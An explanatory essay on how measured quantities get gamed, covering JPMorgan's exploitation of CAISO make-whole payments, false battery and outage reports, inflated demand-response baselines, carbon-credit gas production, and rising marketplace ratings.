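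CAISO runs this auction a day ahead and again in real time. The day-ahead market gives each plant a schedule for every hour of the next day, and the real-time market adjusts it. In real time, a plant can buy back power it has already sold. Suppose a plant sold 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) at $35 each and would spend $30 per MWh on gas to produce them. If the real-time price drops to $25, the owner can buy the power back, keep $10 per MWh and burn no gas. Another plant produces the power more cheaply, so buying back normally saves money overall.

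In a bid, the owner sets one price for starting the plant, another for running it at the lowest output it can reliably sustain, and a third for each additional MWh.

### Why plants receive make-whole payments

Only a plant's bid for output above its minimum can set the market price, so its market revenue may not cover the cost of starting up and running at minimum output. A slow plant that the grid needs at 6 p.m. may also have to run through an afternoon of low prices. The market software minimizes total cost over the day, so it may still choose such a plant. CAISO compares the plant's revenue over 24 hours with its bids and covers any shortfall with a make-whole payment, which it calls bid cost recovery. For example, if a plant bids $100 per MWh for its minimum output and the market price is $30, CAISO adds $70 per MWh.

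According to CAISO's *Tariff Revision and Request for Expedited Treatment* (2011), power-plant owners would probably add their start-up and minimum-output costs to their other bids if they didn't receive make-whole payments. The market price would then no longer reflect the cost of producing one more MWh.

Make-whole payments cover what a plant bid, which can be more than it spent. For minimum output, owners could bid up to twice the running cost that CAISO estimated. This let them recover costs left out of the estimate, but it also meant that a plant could be paid double its costs for running at minimum output if its owner could get the software to choose it.

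### JPMorgan's Strategy A

When JPMorgan took over the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008, it acquired the right to run several gas plants in Southern California. The plants were built in the 1950s and 1960s and usually cost more to run than the market paid for their power. JPMorgan had to pay about $170 million a year in rent on them until 2018, whether they ran or not. Another company had the right to use them until the end of 2010, so JPMorgan rented two other units at Huntington Beach, partly to learn how the California market worked. CAISO rarely chose these units to run, and they lost money for the first eight months of 2010.

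In September, the traders began what FERC calls Strategy A. One of the Huntington Beach units could produce between 91 and about 225 megawatts. They priced its minimum output at $8,199 an hour, or about $90 per MWh, when day-ahead market prices averaged only $30 to $35. That was twice the unit's estimated cost and the most they could bid. They bid the other 134 megawatts at minus $30, the lowest price the rules allowed, in effect offering to pay CAISO to take the power.

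The unit's average price over its full output was (8,199 − 30 × 134) / 225, or about $18.60 per MWh. The software therefore treated a plant that cost around $45 per MWh to run as cheaper than the market price, and often scheduled it well above its minimum.

The unit would have lost money at full output, so JPMorgan bid in real time to buy back everything above the minimum. It usually bid about 20% more than the day-ahead price. When the real-time price was below this bid, the software accepted the bid and cut the unit's output back to 91 megawatts.

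The strategy also relied on a flaw in how CAISO calculated make-whole payments. FERC had ruled in 2006 that plants should not receive them for energy they failed to deliver. CAISO therefore multiplied parts of the calculation by the share of its schedule that a plant had delivered above its minimum. Leaving out some adjustments, the formula was

delivered share = (actual output − minimum output) / (scheduled output − minimum output).

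For a plant that has returned to its minimum output, this share is zero. That took the bids of minus $30 out of the calculation, where they would have reduced the make-whole payment. It also took out the plant's market revenue, including revenue from the 91 megawatts it did produce. CAISO therefore paid the full bid for the minimum output on top of the market price for the same power.

Suppose the price is $32 in both markets for one hour, and running the plant costs $45 per MWh at every level of output. The table compares running at full output with buying back under the original rule and under the rule CAISO introduced in March 2011.

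| | Runs at 225 MW | Back at 91 MW, original rule | Back at 91 MW, March 2011 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market revenue, less buy-back | $7,200 | $2,912 | $2,912 |
| Make-whole payment | $0 | $7,341 | $141 |
| Running cost | $10,125 | $4,095 | $4,095 |
| Profit or loss | −$2,925 | $6,158 | −$1,042 |

The make-whole payment in the middle column is $858 less than the $8,199 bid because of the buy-back. JPMorgan offered to buy back power at $38.40 per MWh but paid only $32, and CAISO deducted this saving on 134 MWh. The traders bid only slightly above the market because of this deduction. A buy-back offer of $1,000 would have almost guaranteed that the unit came back down, but the deduction for a single hour would have been nearly $130,000.

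The real accounts look much like the example. On 22 September 2010, one Huntington Beach unit earned $143,930 in the day-ahead market and spent $71,968 buying power back.

| Huntington Beach unit 4, 22 September 2010 | |
|---|---|
| Market revenue, less buy-back | $71,962 |
| Gas and operating costs | −$106,567 |
| Loss at market prices | −$34,605 |
| Make-whole payment | $159,987 |
| Profit before rent | $125,382 |

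From 8 September 2010 to 10 March 2011, the two units took in $21.9 million from the market and spent $29.5 million on gas and other operating costs. Make-whole payments of $34.6 million turned this loss of $7.6 million into a profit of $27 million before rent. In October 2010 the traders sent executives a "blue sky" projection of $1.5 billion to $2 billion in total profits, after rent, from all the California plants through 2018 if similar bids kept earning similar payments.

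The bids raised total payments enough for CAISO to notice. Monthly make-whole payments had ranged from $5 million to $11 million, but they reached $16 million in December 2010 and passed $20 million in January. CAISO linked about $57 million, or 43% of the $132 million it paid between August and February, to this way of bidding. That was a small amount in a $9 billion market, but electricity users bore most of the cost. FERC's enforcement office also concluded that the bids displaced other plants and altered market prices.

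### Twelve strategies and five rule changes

CAISO asked FERC for an emergency rule change in March 2011. From then on, if a plant reduced its output again in real time, CAISO would count all its day-ahead revenue before calculating the make-whole payment. In the example above, this cuts the payment from $7,341 to $141, and the strategy loses money. CAISO kept the change narrow so that plants with honest reasons to adjust their output would keep their flexibility.

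The bidding stopped for about ten days. CAISO's *Tariff Revision and Request for Waiver of Sixty Day Notice Requirements* (2011), filed in June, describes how variations then appeared in the bids for many of the same plants. By mid-April the bidders had found a profitable one. They bid minus $30 for the last hours of the day, so the software scheduled the plants at high output. For the first hours of the next day they bid close to $1,000. The software planned each day separately and did not take the second bid into account until it had already scheduled the plants based on the first. Because a large plant can only slow down gradually, CAISO had to buy its output after midnight at the owner's price. JPMorgan received $999 per MWh when the market price was about $12.

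FERC later identified JPMorgan as being behind all the bidding that prompted these rule changes, and counted 12 strategies. Most used a physical limit of the plant to tie a cheap offer to an expensive one, as these examples show.

| When and where | Cheap offer | Expensive offer | Why the operator had to take both |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2011, California | Any market price, every third hour | $73 to $98 in the hours between | The plant could not change output fast enough |
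| January to March 2011, California | Any market price for a service that adjusts output downwards | $60 to $88 for energy in the same hours | The service requires output well above the minimum |
| April to June 2011, California | −$30 before midnight | $999 from midnight to 2 a.m. | The plant could only slow down gradually |
| October 2010, Midwest | −$50 to −$60 on Sunday night | $1,000 for 14 hours on Monday | JPMorgan had raised the plant's minimum running time from 4 to 20 hours |
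| 2012, California | −$30 for three hours before midnight | Twice estimated cost for 21 hours the next day | The plant had a minimum running time of 24 hours |

Another strategy depended on human operators, who can order a plant to run outside the market. In April 2011 JPMorgan offered reserve and balancing services for $1, then bid $999 for energy in real time so that the software would cut the plants to their minimum output. At that level they could not provide the services they had sold. In CAISO's example, a unit is supposed to be able to add 60 megawatts within ten minutes. At its minimum it can add only 1.67 megawatts a minute, or about 17 in total, so an operator has to order it up to a level where it responds faster. CAISO paid for such orders at the plant's own bid. Over 24 hours spread across five days, orders to plants using these strategies cost it almost $5.3 million.

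JPMorgan was still making a large profit after the first loophole closed. Between 1 April and 18 June 2011, it received about $26 million in make-whole payments from CAISO, plus $17 million at market prices and $6 million for manual orders. It spent about $29 million on gas and operations, which left roughly $20 million before rent.

CAISO and its counterpart in the Midwest asked FERC five times for rapid rule changes in 2011 and 2012, and FERC approved every request. JPMorgan began 10 of the 12 strategies while FERC's enforcement office was already investigating. That count must include an earlier stage of the investigation, because FERC did not order a formal one until August 2011, after the first eight strategies had ended. From July 2011 to February 2012 the firm bid close to its costs. In March 2012 it put the same group of traders back in charge of the California bids, and they used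 four more strategies before November.

This is good evidence that closing one loophole at a time is a weak defence against a capable firm. It doesn't show that the individual changes failed, since each targeted a particular pattern and the first clearly worked. But other patterns remained possible, because the software had to respect each plant's physical limits and CAISO had to pay the owner's price for whatever those limits forced it to buy.

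In June 2011, CAISO warned that a plant owner could accept any price in some hours and charge a high price in the hours between, but said it had not yet observed this. According to FERC's later order, JPMorgan had already done much the same in January.

Broader rules worked better in two cases. When JPMorgan alternated low and high bids in the Midwest in February 2011, the market's software allowed no make-whole payments for the hours when the plant was changing its output, and the firm lost $139,000 in a day. In California, a rule that replaced high bids with the market rate when the grid needed a particular plant saved $227 million in 2012, according to CAISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013). Almost all of that related to JPMorgan's plants. The figure probably overstates the benefit, because JPMorgan might not have bid so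 high if CAISO had been certain to look for another way to meet the need. The rule did not require CAISO to anticipate the next trick, but it can also underpay a plant whose costs really are high.

### Can a bid that the rules allow be manipulation?

JPMorgan agreed in July 2013 to pay a $285 million penalty and return $125 million, of which $124 million went to California and $1 million to the Midwest. It admitted the facts of its bidding but neither admitted nor denied that it had broken the law.

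The legal question was hard because most of the bids complied with the market's detailed rules. CAISO had acknowledged in its first filing that owners could register a high price for minimum output and bid minus $30 for the rest, and that neither practice was a problem in itself. The clearest exception was the Midwest plant's 20-hour minimum running time. JPMorgan's own compliance staff had written in an email that this broke the rules.

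FERC relied on its general ban on manipulation, which covers any practice that operates as a fraud in connection with buying or selling electricity, if the firm has the necessary intent. Its enforcement office concluded that JPMorgan's bids "falsely appeared economic" to the software. JPMorgan expected to lose money at market prices. It bid to trigger payments meant for owners trying in good faith to profit in the market, and CAISO got nothing extra in return.

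*FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices*, a note published by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine the day after the order, calls this application of the ban noteworthy because the bids appeared consistent with CAISO's rules and the payment formulas were entirely objective.

JPMorgan has a reasonable case. A bid is an offer to trade, and nobody has to offer power at cost. The offers were also binding, so if the real-time price had risen above JPMorgan's buy-back bid, the unit would have had to produce power however large the loss. Firms should also be able to tell in advance what a rule forbids. CAISO wrote the formula, and it also made mistakes in applying its rules. In June 2013 FERC let it reclaim $52 million it had overpaid to generators, about $35 million of it from JPMorgan.

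FERC responded that no list of forbidden bids could be complete. After Enron's schemes in California, Congress gave the agency broad powers in 2005 so that it would not always be reacting to past misconduct. FERC also argued that conduct can deceive without any false statement. It cited a case in which a trader made sham trades, which no specific rule prohibited, to earn a reward for high trading volume.

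JPMorgan's answers to CAISO's market monitor, the office that watches for abuse, also hurt its case. When the monitor asked about the bids in March and April 2011, the traders said they wanted CAISO to choose the plants and wanted to respond to the real-time market, but they did not mention make-whole payments. The monitor also asked why they bid minus $30 instead of accepting any market price. They replied that accepting any price might pay too little, but did not mention that it would have made the plants ineligible for make-whole payments. FERC ended its order with a reminder to be candid with investigators.

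CAISO suggested asking whether such bids would make sense without the windfall. That test is too broad on its own, because a slow plant with honest bids may also need a make-whole payment to break even. A better test is whether the operator would have chosen the plant if it had known what the plant cost to run. By this test Strategy A was gaming, since CAISO had little reason to schedule a plant that cost $45 to run when power was selling for $30 to $35. But the test needs reliable cost estimates, and it doesn't determine whether a bid is illegal. JPMorgan settled, so no court ruled on whether its bids were illegal.

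### Batteries that left the market when prices rose

Batteries now compete in the same markets, and some owners have collected make-whole payments they should not have received. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) describes how the owners of two large California batteries, Crimson 1 and Crimson 2, reported far more stored energy at midnight than the batteries held. On four dates in 2022 and 2023, they also reported that a battery had to be empty before an outage when it did not. The software therefore scheduled the batteries to sell power first, even though the owners were asking close to $1,000 per MWh. The owners received $2.47 million in make-whole payments, nearly $2.2 million of it for two days in January 2023.

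As in JPMorgan's midnight strategy, the software had to accept a very high bid because of a physical limit, but here the reported limit was false. FERC's enforcement office found the reports misleading but did not allege manipulation. The owners agreed to return the money and pay a $1 million penalty, without admitting or denying the violations.

The renewable energy company Terra-Gen made money by ignoring signals from California's grid operator, CAISO, when following them would have been expensive. Between July 2020 and April 2022, it sold CAISO a service called regulation down from a 65-megawatt battery system in Kern County. Terra-Gen had to leave the batteries under CAISO's automatic control so they could absorb surplus power from the grid when CAISO signalled, and it had to buy that power at the real-time price.

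When the price was high, Terra-Gen reported unjustified outages or disconnected the batteries from CAISO's control. According to Utility Dive's coverage of the settlement, the company did not do this when CAISO wanted the batteries to sell. This difference is strong evidence of intent, because real faults would not depend on whether the company was about to buy or sell.

CAISO charged Terra-Gen for failing to follow the signal, but the charges were smaller than the cost of buying expensive power. McGuireWoods' *FERC Settlements Reflect Enforcement Focus on Generators’ Failure to Provide Value* quotes an email in which the executive who devised the scheme wrote that if CAISO told the battery to absorb power at a high price, "we will leave the market, resulting in only a small portion of lost revenue". Terra-Gen gained $681,007 over 262 hours, or about $2,600 an hour.

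In April 2026 Terra-Gen agreed to return the gain and pay a penalty of $4.95 million, about seven times the gain. JPMorgan's penalty was a little over twice the sum it returned. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because Terra-Gen's penalty also covered a misleading report. An earlier settlement required Terra-Gen to tell FERC about any known violations. It left this one out, although the same executive had told colleagues by email that "we did violate the tariff". The company has since dismissed him. Terra-Gen (2026) says it has also commissioned an outside audit and hired compliance staff.

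Terra-Gen's conduct was easier to judge than JPMorgan's because an investigator can check an outage report against the state of the equipment. JPMorgan's offers were real, and only their purpose was in dispute. According to FERC's summary of the settlement, Terra-Gen admitted every violation except manipulation, which it neither admitted nor denied despite the false outages and a written plan. JPMorgan had also neither admitted nor denied manipulation 13 years earlier.

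In November 2025 FERC's enforcement staff said a common theme of their recent cases was that a company must provide the value it is paid for. This principle covers both firms, but FERC can enforce it only after the fact. CAISO could have removed much of Terra-Gen's motive beforehand by making the charge for leaving rise with the real-time price, so that a company could not save money by disconnecting its battery when power was expensive.

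## Electricity customers and sellers paid for reductions against a baseline

Some grid operators pay customers to use less electricity. A meter cannot measure the electricity that a customer chose not to use, so the operators compare actual use with a *baseline*, an estimate of what the customer would have used without the payment. Customers can push this estimate up, and companies can sell reductions that would have happened anyway.

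### Paying people not to use power

Demand response programmes pay customers to use less electricity when power is scarce, such as on hot afternoons when air conditioners push demand to its peak. Cutting demand for a few hours can cost less than running extra power plants. Often a company called an *aggregator* recruits factories, shops or households, promises the utility or grid operator a certain reduction and passes on part of the payment. In the United States, aggregators can offer these reductions in wholesale electricity markets, where they compete with power plants.

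The customer earns a reward for each kWh by which its use falls below the baseline. This credited reduction has two parts:

credited reduction = (true baseline − actual use) + (estimated baseline − true baseline).

The true baseline is the electricity a customer would otherwise have used. The real saving, G in the formula M = G + X, is the true baseline minus actual use. X is the error in the estimated baseline, and a customer who raises it earns money without saving any electricity.

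Baseline errors cost money even if nobody games them, because programmes usually pay for use below the baseline but don't charge for use above it. Suppose a customer with a baseline of 100 kWh ignores the programme and uses 90 kWh on half of the event days and 110 kWh on the rest. It is paid for a 10 kWh reduction on half of the days, even though its average use equals its baseline. *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (Wang and Tang, 2020) cites a case study in which a utility paid out at least half of its revenue in rebates solely because its baselines were inaccurate.

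### California's ten-day average

CAISO uses a baseline called the 10/10 method (Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues, 2017, *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs*). It averages the customer's use over the ten most recent similar days without an event. To adjust for conditions on the day, the operator multiplies this average by the ratio of the customer's use in the couple of hours before the event to its average use at the same time on those ten days. The adjustment can change the baseline by at most 20% in either direction.

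A same-day adjustment makes sense because a heatwave can push demand far above its recent average, but it also lets the customer change its baseline within hours. For example, a customer with a steady load of 100 kWh an hour could switch on idle equipment and use 120 kWh in the hour before a one-hour event, then go back to 100 kWh. If, for simplicity, the adjustment is based on that single hour, the adjusted baseline is 100 × 120/100 = 120 kWh, so the operator credits the customer with 20 kWh it never saved. At a reward of $0.50 per kWh, this earns $10. The wasted power costs $3 at a retail price of $0.15 per kWh, leaving a profit of $7.

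The profit grows with the length of the event because the adjustment raises the baseline for every hour. If the event lasts four hours, the customer earns $40 from the same $3 of wasted power. The customer can also be overpaid when it makes a real cut. If it reduces its use to 80 kWh during a one-hour event, it is paid for saving 40 kWh when it saved only 20.

Muthirayan and colleagues conclude that every customer in their model would inflate its use by the full 20%, because the reward exceeds the retail price. Only the cap limits this gaming, but it also makes the baseline less accurate for customers whose use really has changed. For example, a workshop that normally uses 100 kWh an hour might close for the day and use only 10. A full adjustment would lower its baseline to 10 kWh, but the cap stops it at 80. The workshop then earns $35 an hour for a closure it had planned anyway.

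### Inflating the average itself

Customers can also raise the average by using more power on ordinary days, although this takes longer to pay off. Wang and Tang list the weekday rules of three grid operators, including PJM, which covers all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. The table shows what a customer gains by wasting 1 kWh on one ordinary day, at the same prices as before. The figures are for one-hour events at the same time of day as the waste, and leave out same-day adjustments.

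| Grid operator | Days in the average | Rise in baseline | Events needed for a profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | Highest 4 of the last 5 | 0.25 kWh | 2 |
| New York | Highest 5 of the last 10 | 0.20 kWh | 2 |
| California | All of the last 10 | 0.10 kWh | 4 |

A day of inflated electricity use keeps raising a customer's payments until newer ordinary days replace it in the baseline average. The average excludes event days, so the operator keeps using the same inflated baseline during a run of events.

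Wang and Tang model a customer who plans ahead without knowing when events will come. They prove that the customer earns most by using more than it otherwise would on ordinary days and less on event days. The programme still relieves shortages, but it also increases consumption at other times. They also find that a customer whose baseline is too low may not respond, because it would have to make an unpaid cut before it earned anything. An operator that sets low baselines to discourage gaming could therefore lose some real reductions.

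An operator can also estimate a customer's baseline from the use of similar customers who were not asked to cut. Such control groups are more accurate, but the operator has to recruit and meter additional customers. Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* that control groups also don't remove the incentive to game if the operator still adjusts for each customer's own recent use. They recognize that baseline methods need this adjustment for accuracy, but call it the main cause of the incentive to inflate the baseline.

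### The stadium lights at Camden Yards

Camden Yards, a baseball stadium in Baltimore, is the best-known case of a customer raising its electricity use so that it could then show a reduction. The stadium switched on its lights before a test of how much it could reduce its demand, then switched them off. Enerwise, the aggregator that had sold the stadium's demand response, settled the case with FERC in 2013.

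The trick resembles the California example, but a false test result can do more harm than a false credit for one event. Operators run tests to find out how much demand a customer could cut in an emergency, so a false result may lead them to count on a reduction that nobody can deliver. The stadium's lights were a particularly poor source of emergency reductions because they are normally off on days without a game, and the stadium would be unlikely to turn them off during a night game.

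This case was also easier to judge than most. A stadium has little use for floodlights just before a daytime test, but a factory's consumption could rise for many reasons. Even an honest customer might use more power before an event, for example by cooling an office building in advance so that the air conditioning can be switched off later. That helps the grid during the event, but it also raises the baseline under a same-day adjustment. An operator that saw only meter readings could not distinguish this customer from one that had turned on idle machines.

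### Factories that made more waste gas in order to destroy it

Carbon markets have the same problem when they pay a factory to destroy a pollutant that it can produce at will. HFC-23 is a waste gas from the production of HCFC-22, a refrigerant. Over a century, a tonne of it warms the climate more than ten thousand times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a factory could earn credits by destroying the gas and sell them to buyers who needed to meet emission targets. The baseline was the amount of gas the factory would otherwise have released.

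A factory that earns carbon credits for destroying a waste gas can profit by producing more of it, because destroying the gas can cost far less than the credits are worth. Schneider and Kollmuss studied Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or SF6, both powerful greenhouse gases, in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (2015). Every project raised its production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once it could earn credits for the extra gas. This timing is strong evidence that the credits caused the increase.

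A factory that destroys all its extra gas harms the climate only through the credits it sells. Each credit lets its buyer emit more, and no real reduction offsets those emissions. The wasted electricity in the California example has a similar effect, since the operator pays for a reduction that doesn't help it meet peak demand.

### American Efficient and the refrigerators people already bought

American Efficient, a company in Durham, North Carolina, could earn money from a baseline without changing anyone's electricity use. It sold energy savings in capacity markets, which pay suppliers in advance to be available when demand is high. Companies that reduce consumption can also sell in these markets, because the grid needs fewer power plants when consumption falls.

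American Efficient bought sales data on efficient light bulbs, appliances and other products from manufacturers and from retailers such as Lowe's, Home Depot and Walmart. It calculated how much electricity the products would save and sold the savings at auction. According to INDY Week, the company paid retailers as little as 12 cents per refrigerator and less per light bulb. In principle, these payments encouraged shops to promote efficient products, so the relevant baseline was what people would have bought without them.

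In April 2026 FERC found that American Efficient had committed fraud for more than ten years. FERC (2026) concluded that the company had played no role in producing the savings it claimed, and ordered it to pay a $722 million penalty and return $410 million plus interest. Over the years, PJM's auctions alone had accepted more than 20 gigawatts of these supposed savings as capacity. According to Troutman Energy Report (2026), nearly all of the repayment was due to PJM, with about $2 million for MISO, the grid operator in the Midwest.

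American Efficient denies wrongdoing. It argues that FERC misunderstood its contracts and its method of measuring savings, and that PJM approved its participation more than 30 times. The approvals are a serious point in its favour, because PJM had many chances to object. But they count for less if PJM did not know how the business worked, and FERC found that the company had withheld key information from grid operators.

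FERC also relied on a former policy director at an affiliated company, who testified that American Efficient did not believe it was causing any energy efficiency. The company called her a "disgruntled employee". Carolina Journal describes a more important finding, that American Efficient claimed savings from products sold before it had signed agreements with the businesses that supplied the data. Payments agreed to later could not have caused these sales, which the company called "historicals".

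For later sales, FERC said American Efficient had not shown that its payments led shops to promote efficient products or customers to buy them. The company could have tested this by paying some shops and not others, then comparing their sales. Without that comparison, no one can tell from sales records, even accurate ones, how much electricity the payments saved. The refrigerators were real and may well have used less power than older models, but customers might have bought just as many without the payments.

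Other operators acted against the company before FERC did. According to National Law Review, New England's grid operator partly disqualified it in 2019, and MISO disqualified it completely in March 2021. FERC began its investigation that May, after the independent market monitors for PJM and MISO referred the company to it. American Efficient still received a $26 million bonus for electricity it had supposedly saved during a winter storm in 2022.

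PJM and MISO have since decided to stop buying energy efficiency in their capacity markets. FERC approved these decisions in 2024 and 2025, and a federal appeals court upheld PJM's in February 2026. This prevents similar claims, but it also excludes any company that really does persuade people to use less power. According to Mondaq, American Efficient had over 70% of PJM's energy efficiency market, so PJM probably lost few real savings by closing it.

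The penalty may be hard to collect. American Efficient filed for bankruptcy on 18 July 2026, with assets of $1 million to $10 million and liabilities of about $1.4 billion. FERC's order also covers its parent company, Modern Energy, and four other affiliates, so the bankruptcy doesn't necessarily end the matter.

The courts have not yet decided whether American Efficient committed fraud. If a company does not pay a penalty within 60 days, FERC has to sue in a federal district court, which considers the evidence afresh. That period ended in mid-June, but FERC's public records listed no suit as of 22 July. American Efficient sued FERC in January 2025, arguing that the agency's process violates its right to a jury trial. In November 2025 a judge refused to halt FERC's proceedings, partly because the company could still get a fresh hearing in court, as Steptoe explains. The court had not decided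 the constitutional claims as of July 2026.

### Reductions with no customer behind them

Other companies have faced cases over whether customers had agreed to the reductions the companies sold. FERC's case against Ketchup Caddy concerned fraudulent registrations of demand response customers, and the aggregator Voltus settled a case about reductions it had sold without contracts for them. An operator can catch this kind of claim by checking contracts or contacting the customers. It doesn't need to estimate a baseline, because a customer who never agreed to cut its use can't be expected to do so.

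Tests and penalties can also expose companies that have nothing to deliver. In November 2025 FERC accepted stricter rules from MISO on when a demand response provider must cut its load to prove that it can. In October 2026 it approved tougher penalties for providers that fail to perform (Howland 2026, *FERC approves tougher MISO penalties for nonperforming demand-side resources*). Two FERC commissioners asked market participants to watch whether the penalties drive out providers that perform well. They have reason to worry, because the penalties also fall on honest customers who can't always predict their own use. Camden Yards shows that a customer can game a test if the operator measures the reduction against the customer's use just before the test.

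### Asking customers for their own baselines

Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues propose a *self-reported baseline mechanism*, in which operators ask customers to report their baselines instead of estimating them. Customers have to report before they know whether they will have to cut their use, which is meant to discourage them from lying.

1. Each customer reports how much power it expects to use and how much a kWh is worth to it.
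2. The aggregator sorts customers by the value they reported and divides them into groups. It picks a group at random, then calls on the customers in it who reported the lowest values, until their baselines add up to the reduction it needs.
3. A customer who gets a call earns a reward for each kWh by which its use falls below its reported baseline.
4. A customer who does not get a call pays a penalty for each kWh by which its use falls below its reported baseline. The penalty is at least the retail price.

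The customer from the California example shows why telling the truth pays. It expects to use 100 kWh but reports 120. If it gets a call, the false 20 kWh earn it an extra $10, as before. If it doesn't, it has to waste 20 kWh at a cost of $3 or pay a penalty of at least $3. If the chance of a call is 20%, its expected gain is 0.2 × $10 = $2 and its expected loss is 0.8 × $3 = $2.40, so the lie costs it 40 cents on average. Reporting less than 100 kWh doesn't help either, since it would reduce the reward after a call and save nothing otherwise.

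In general, exaggeration doesn't pay as long as

chance of a call ≤ retail price / (reward + retail price).

With these prices, the limit is 0.15/0.65, or about 23%. Muthirayan and colleagues also prove that if the chance is above the limit, a customer does best to report the highest baseline it can. An aggregator that sets the chance even slightly too high could therefore get reported baselines that are far too high.

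The mechanism also gives customers a reason to report the value of their power truthfully. A customer's reward depends on what others report, and equals the highest value among the customers the aggregator would have called if that customer were absent, minus the retail price. Overstating the value of its power can't raise a customer's reward, but may make it miss a call worth taking. If it understates the value, it may have to give up power for less than it is worth. Honest bidding makes sense for the same reason in an auction where the winner pays the runner-up's bid.

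An aggregator saves money if it knows how much each customer values electricity. Muthirayan and colleagues calculate an example using typical figures for households in northern California, where a kWh is worth between $0.30 and $1.30 to different customers. If customers report only their baselines, the aggregator has to offer everyone a reward high enough for the most reluctant customer, $1.15. That limits each customer's chance of being called on to about 11.5%, so the aggregator has to recruit more than 170 customers for a reduction that 20 could deliver. The total cost is $1.51 per kWh saved. If customers also report their values, the cost falls to $0.84, not far above the theoretical minimum of $0.71.

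### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that customers know exactly how much power they will use, act alone, and do not know how the aggregator sorts them into groups. Customers who knew each other could try to agree to report high values, because each one's reward depends on what the others report.

The model's most important assumption is that each kWh is worth the same to a customer up to its baseline, and that anything beyond that is worth nothing. A customer who exaggerates by 1 kWh and gets no call therefore loses the full retail price of that kWh. Real customers usually have some use for a little more power, such as cooling a room slightly more. The last kWh they buy is worth about what they pay for it, and the next one is worth only slightly less. A small exaggeration then costs them almost nothing when they don't get a call, so some exaggeration is always profitable.

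Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues allow for this in their 2019 paper, and also for uncertainty about how much power a customer will need. Customers report only a baseline, because they may not know what a kWh is worth to them. The penalty grows with the square of the difference between reported and actual use. The average exaggeration is then

(d + λ) × reward × p / (1 − p),

where p is the chance of a call, d measures how strongly the customer responds to price, and a larger λ means a milder penalty. When the chance of a call falls from one in two to one in ten, exaggeration falls by a factor of nine, but it reaches zero only if nobody ever gets a call. Vuelvas, Ruiz and Gruosso (2018), in *Limiting gaming opportunities on incentive-based demand response programs*, reach a similar result for a contract in which customers who don't get a call must pay for at least the baseline they reported.

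A low chance of a call means the aggregator needs more customers, ten times as many if it calls on only a tenth of them. Because demand is uncertain, even an honest customer may use more or less than it forecast and have to pay a penalty, which may deter it from joining. The 2019 paper suggests charging nothing for small differences, but customers can then exaggerate by roughly the amount allowed.

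Wang and Tang doubt that self-reporting would work, because the effort may put customers off and the models simplify too much. Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues reply that events are rare and that building energy-management software could forecast and report the baseline. Their reply addresses the effort better than the simplification. Self-reporting seems most promising for large customers with predictable loads. Self-reporting would not have settled the dispute over American Efficient, because the mechanism relies on a meter to check whether a customer used the power it reported, and a meter can't show whether a shopper would have bought the same refrigerator anyway.

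## Marketplace ratings that rise without better service

Ratings in an online marketplace can become much less informative even if no seller cheats. Many buyers don't like to harm the people they rate, so they give high marks for poor work. Average scores then rise even though the service hasn't improved.

### What a reputation system is for

A reputation system collects ratings from past buyers and shows them to future ones. Buyers often can't judge quality before they pay, so bad sellers can pass themselves off as good ones, and any seller can do careless work once hired. Ratings help buyers avoid the bad sellers. They also give every seller a reason to take care, because a low score drives away future customers.

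The operator rarely sees the work and relies on buyers to rate it. In the formula M = G + X, M is the rating, G is the quality of the service, and X includes the buyer's leniency. A lenient buyer raises X, but this isn't gaming by the seller, who may have done nothing to earn or request the extra star.

### Rising scores in five marketplaces

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers had become substantially more positive in five online marketplaces. The paper has the most data on a labour platform where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. The other four were a second labour platform, a home-sharing site, a rental marketplace and a service that assigns a nearby provider to each customer.

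A longer manuscript, *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020), describes how ratings rose on the main platform it studies. Employers there score each worker from one to five on six aspects of the job, such as skills and communication, and the platform combines these scores into one rating. The average rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, with almost half of the increase in 2007. The share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%.

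Scores can rise without employers becoming more lenient. The platform might have attracted better workers, lost its worst ones or learned to match people better. Filippas and colleagues call the part of the rise that comes from lower standards *reputation inflation*, by analogy with prices, which can rise because goods improve or because money buys less.

### Higher satisfaction or lower standards?

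The researchers could not observe satisfaction directly, so they looked for a second measure less prone to inflation and used employers' written comments. Comments are harder to compare across workers than scores and less prominent on the site. The researchers trained a program on comments from the earliest quarter of their data to predict the numerical score that accompanied each one. They then applied it to later comments to estimate what score the same words would have earned under the early standards.

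The average score rose from 3.96 in the earliest quarter to 4.86 at the beginning of 2016, but the score predicted from the comments reached only 4.25. Filippas and colleagues attribute this gap of 0.61, or 67.7% of the total rise of 0.90, to inflation. When they trained the program on a larger sample from later years, the share was 56.6%.

*Reputation in the Long-Run*, a 2017 working paper by Filippas and Horton, attributed 35–45% or more of the increase in ratings to inflation. The abstract of the 2022 journal version gives no percentage and attributes "much of the observed increase" to inflation.

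Filippas and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds because comments can inflate too. One employer praised "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". But the method could also overstate inflation. A comment such as "thank you" reveals little, so the program gives it close to the average score of the training period. If the employers who write it have become happier since then, the program counts the improvement as inflation. The true share could therefore be lower than two-thirds.

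Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015, so it is hard to doubt that rating standards fell.

The researchers also checked whether a changing mix of users or jobs could explain the rise. Scores rose in much the same way for first-time and experienced employers, for new and experienced workers, and for jobs under $100 and over $1,000. They also rose whether an employer was hiring a worker for the first time or again, so the rise doesn't come only from employers rehiring workers they like. These checks can't rule out an improvement that affected every group, so the comparison with a second measure matters more.

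This comparison covers only the main platform. Filippas said in *Five-Star Rating?* (2022), an announcement by the journal's publisher, INFORMS, that scores had risen across a variety of marketplaces and that greater satisfaction was not the reason. But for the other four platforms, the evidence shows only that scores rose, not why.

### What employers admitted in private

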